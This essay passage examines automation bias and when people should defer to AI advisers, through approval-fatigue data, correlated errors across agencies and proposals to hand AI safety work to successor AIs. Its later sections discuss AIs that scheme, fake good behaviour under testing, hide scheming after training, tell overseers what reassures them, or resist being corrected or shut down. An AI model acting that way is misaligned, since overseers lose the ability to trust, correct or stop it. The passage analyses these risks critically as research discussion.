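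People who notice contrary evidence may still follow the machine. In a 1992 simulator study, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with one quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish people who follow a machine without looking at the evidence from people who look at it and follow the machine anyway. They compare not looking to negligence, but following the machine against the evidence troubles them more, because they think it interferes with people's autonomy and their duty to exercise judgment when the stakes are high.

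Whether such a person is at fault depends on the odds. Suppose the checklist is wrong once in 10,000 fires, the engine gauge is wrong once in 100, and they fail independently. When the two disagree, the checklist is right about 99 percent of the time, so the pilot should follow it even though he can see the gauge. Jovchevski and colleagues can accept this, since they object to trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. But the pilot can stay within that limit only if somebody has measured how reliable the checklist and the gauge are.

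The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the same bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias varies with the task and with how accountable people are. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where human judgment should have been most useful. Seeing the model's two leading answers made people much more accurate on the questions the model got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the ones it got wrong. When the model was wrong, people adopted a wrong answer from it more often than not.

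Repeated approval requests can make people worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97 percent of the actions its coding agent asks permission to take. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. In a more worrying result, reported by the company blog Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the share they blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) makes the general point that people can keep reviewing and approving an AI agent's work while paying only superficial attention to it.

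According to Hyrax, users also reject 39 percent of the *plans* that the agent proposes. They may want something different rather than have found a mistake. Still, the rejection rate suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional large decision than to a stream of small ones. If so, Kuflik was right to put periodic review ahead of the power to overrule each decision.

His pilot can easily see a mountain in the window, and his patient can easily tell that a doctor is drunk. The judge lacks this advantage, because bad moral advice may look exactly like good moral advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign that a chatbot's answer was accurate. Even if a tenth of the sentences her adviser recommends are unjust, a judge who stays alert for obvious failures may never see one.

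Some specialists in how people work with machines have reluctantly concluded that people should generally not rely on a machine for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than they are, because they can't reliably supervise a machine that is nearly always right. A merely good machine may be the most dangerous kind. For example, suppose a doctor working alone misreads 30 scans in 1,000. When an AI helps her, she never overrules it when it is right, but she checks it less carefully the better it is.

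| AI | Scans it misreads in 1,000 | Mistakes she catches | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30 |
| Mediocre | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Good | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Excellent | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The mediocre AI helps because she stays alert and uses it as a second opinion. The good one leaves her worse off than no AI at all, because she becomes complacent and misses its errors. She is complacent with the excellent one too, but it makes so few errors that this hardly matters.

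This threshold is a sensible condition for deference but hard to apply where standards are vague. A hospital can find out which row of the table applies to it, but a court might believe its adviser is excellent when it is only good, and its judges would be just as relaxed as if they were right.

Another approach is to defer only where mistakes do little harm. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers the whole population for injuries, designed a system that could accept straightforward claims automatically but couldn't decline any, and sent doubtful ones to staff. If the system wrongly accepted a claim, the public paid money it didn't owe, but no injured person lost money because of a machine. A court can't easily copy this arrangement, because a sentence that is too short may wrong the victim and one that is too long wrongs the offender.

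### When everyone follows the same adviser

An average error rate also doesn't show how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 100 regional health agencies each decide every year whether to stock up on a drug for the winter. Each makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In a typical year, about 10 agencies get it wrong. The chance that 30 or more get it wrong in the same year is about 1 in 40 million, and the chance that all 100 do is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

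Now suppose the agencies all follow one AI that is wrong 1 percent of the time. The average number of mistakes falls from 10 a year to 1. But on average, no agency makes a mistake in 99 years out of 100, and all of them do in the remaining year.

The agencies should all follow the AI if each mistake does the same harm however many others there are, as with 100 offices issuing parking permits. The drug may be different. If 10 agencies run short, the other 90 can lend them supplies, and perhaps nobody dies, but if all 100 run short, there is nobody to borrow from. By all following the AI, the agencies would exchange regular, repairable mistakes for a rare disaster, even though each was right to think that the AI was more reliable than its own staff.

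The example makes sharing an AI adviser look a little worse than it is, because human mistakes aren't independent either. Officials attend the same universities and read the same guidelines, so all 100 agencies might well have missed the same epidemic without the AI. Sharing an adviser does less harm the more often the agencies would make the same mistakes anyway.

Some agencies could also keep deciding for themselves. If 20 did so while the other 80 followed the AI, the average would be 2.8 mistakes a year (2 from the 20 and 0.8 from the 80). In the AI's bad year, about 18 of the 20 would still have stocked the drug. Whether that protection is worth an average of 1.8 extra mistakes a year depends on how bad the worst year would be. Using several AIs would add fewer mistakes, but the AIs might fail together, as Butler and Finelli feared separately written programs would. Kuflik quotes the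 software engineer Nancy Leveson, who reported that such programs had not failed independently in any experiment that tested for this.

Universal deference also makes mistakes harder to discover. An agency that has bought too little can notice that its neighbours bought more and ask why. If they all bought the same amount on the same advice, they learn nothing from comparing, and background oversight loses one of its best sources of evidence.

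Machine errors may also be more extreme than human ones. Practical Ethics gives the example of two simple pricing algorithms whose price war raised the price of a book about flies to $23 million, a mistake no bookseller would have made. Suppose human judges get 10 burglary sentences in 100 wrong by six months each, which adds up to 60 months of unjust punishment or leniency. If an AI gets only 1 in 100 wrong, but gives that burglar 20 years too many, it does four times as much harm (240 months) with a tenth as many errors.

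People can at least spot a mistaken 20-year sentence for burglary. A legal maximum would prevent it, and any judge would question it, just as Kuflik's pilot would notice a mountain. Human leaders also make extreme errors, such as starting ruinous wars. An extreme error is more dangerous when it looks ordinary at first, as it might in a policy whose effects take 20 years to appear. The Practical Ethics post describes its writer's deliberate reliance on better-informed people for many moral questions. He occasionally checks their reasoning to make sure he agrees with it. He expects such checks to become harder as machines adopt strategies that people find unintuitive, provided the results nearly always turn out well.

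### Handing safety work to AIs

Some researchers expect people to face this choice over AI safety itself, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay from the non-profit Redwood Research, discusses letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. The essay calls this deferring, though most of it is delegation.

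Its author expects refusal to become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible". An AI only as capable as the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast. A laboratory whose staff insisted on following every step of the AI's work would fall behind a rival whose staff didn't, and might then be unable to protect anyone from the rival's less careful systems.

Unlike the reason for deference in premise 3, this one depends on what will happen if people don't defer, so it can apply even to an adviser they have little reason to trust. The author accepts that with very little time left, it could make sense as a last resort to defer to AIs that were probably working against us. If all the laboratories could agree to wait, most of the pressure would disappear. The author says that deferring in a rush is hugely risky, and would much prefer to gain more time.

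Redwood Research sets demanding conditions for deference to go well:

- The AIs must not be *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims of their own while appearing to cooperate.
- They must do their honest best on questions where nobody can check the answer, such as what the overall strategy should be.
- Their judgment should be about as good as that of top human experts.
- They must stay this way through the equivalent of years or decades of human work.
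- They must remain *corrigible*, which means that they let an agreed group of people correct them or shut them down.

The essay also recommends handing work over to AIs soon after they become capable enough to do it, rather than waiting for much more powerful ones, because more capable AIs are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. People could begin with partial deference, for instance by keeping strategy for themselves until AIs are good at it.

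These first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect. If they were good enough, they would make their successors more trustworthy than themselves, and those successors would do the same. The author calls this hoped-for condition the "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how hard it would be to reach.

The chance that every handover goes well depends heavily on whether each generation reduces the risk for the next. Suppose there are 20 handovers, and the first has a 5 percent chance of going wrong. If the risk stays at 5 percent each time, the chance that all 20 go well is 36 percent. If each generation halves the risk for the next, the chance is about 90 percent.

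People would keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how the Earth should be governed. This resembles Moor's exception, and Johnson's objection to it applies here too. The essay itself gives the example of an AI that lobbies a government on safety and has to decide how much persuasion is acceptable. That is a question about values, and it would come up during the supposedly technical work.

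All this falls far short of proof. The essay mostly assumes that someone else has dealt with scheming and with AIs that behave differently when tested. Even then, its author doesn't expect tests to provide high levels of assurance, partly because people would test AIs on small projects and then trust them with projects too large to run even once as a trial. The author guesses that AIs given a good start would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over other dangers. That figure assumes the handover succeeds, and the author is very uncertain how to estimate the chance of that.

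The plan also makes Kuflik's condition harder to meet. The author says that under full deference, people would be in trouble if the AIs turned out to be badly misaligned. People would still have the right to withdraw the AIs' authority, but they could exercise it only if the AIs let them, whereas a patient can walk out on a drunken doctor without her cooperation. Corrigible AIs would cooperate, but background oversight is supposed to check, among other things, whether the AIs really are corrigible.

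The author also worries that a company might reject good advice from its AIs, such as advice to slow down, or train them not to say things that embarrass it. The company would then have taken on the risks of deference and lost much of the benefit.

Another difficulty is that the human experts disagree. The author thinks their level of judgment would probably still be good enough, especially if the AIs combined several styles of reasoning. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on such questions, objected that the experts themselves each act on their own view instead of combining views. This suggests that they either don't believe in combining views or share a bias against it, and AIs modelled on them might inherit the bias. The author replied that top human experts would probably be good enough even with such biases, but agreed to think further about companies' reluctance to combine views.

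### Passing the buck

An earlier proposal for "passing the buck" to AI relied on a similar chain of successors. People would only need to build AIs that they could trust to work out how to make vastly superhuman AI safe. As an example, its author imagined an AI that faithfully simulates a leading safety researcher doing three months of work. Copies of it would build and check a simulation that could do six months of work, which would help to build one that could do a year's, and so on up to many decades. Each step would be small, so each generation would mainly have to make sure that the next wasn't faking its good behaviour.

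Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher in the example, asked how the chain could start. If people can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones, they will reward the AI for arguments that merely convince them. He imagined a foundation that wants an AI to tell it honestly whether its forecasts about AI are groundless. Whenever the foundation holds an essay contest on its mistakes, the judges give the prize to somebody who reassures them. An AI trained on those judges' choices would learn to reassure them. He also compared the chain to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140.

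The proposal's author answered that the people at the start couldn't force the final AIs to behave, but could have good reason to trust them if each generation had been right to trust the next. That answers the comparison, but it makes the whole chain depend on the first AI being honest. The author accepted that ensuring this was the main problem for people to solve.

Another critic asked what people should do if they caught an AI scheming. Training it to stop might only teach it to hide its intentions better, and they would have trouble telling the difference. A defender suggested rejecting the AI and starting again with another method, without ever training against the warning sign. Teachers similarly keep the final exam secret so that pupils can't prepare for those particular questions. This should help, but if people try enough methods, one may eventually produce an AI that passes because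 its scheming is too subtle for the test.

Another objection was that ten researchers with three months each can't necessarily do what one researcher could do in thirty months, because some thoughts depend on earlier ones and people lose a lot when they hand over notes. Combining safe parts also doesn't guarantee a safe whole. The author conceded that the chain of simulations was probably a very inefficient method and was only an illustration. In practice, the author expected developers to train the first such AIs mostly on tasks with answers that a computer can check. The hope is that an AI that learns to do those tasks well will also give honest and sound advice on questions that nobody can check. Baig and colleagues' tests of models on safety proposals give little support to that hope so far.
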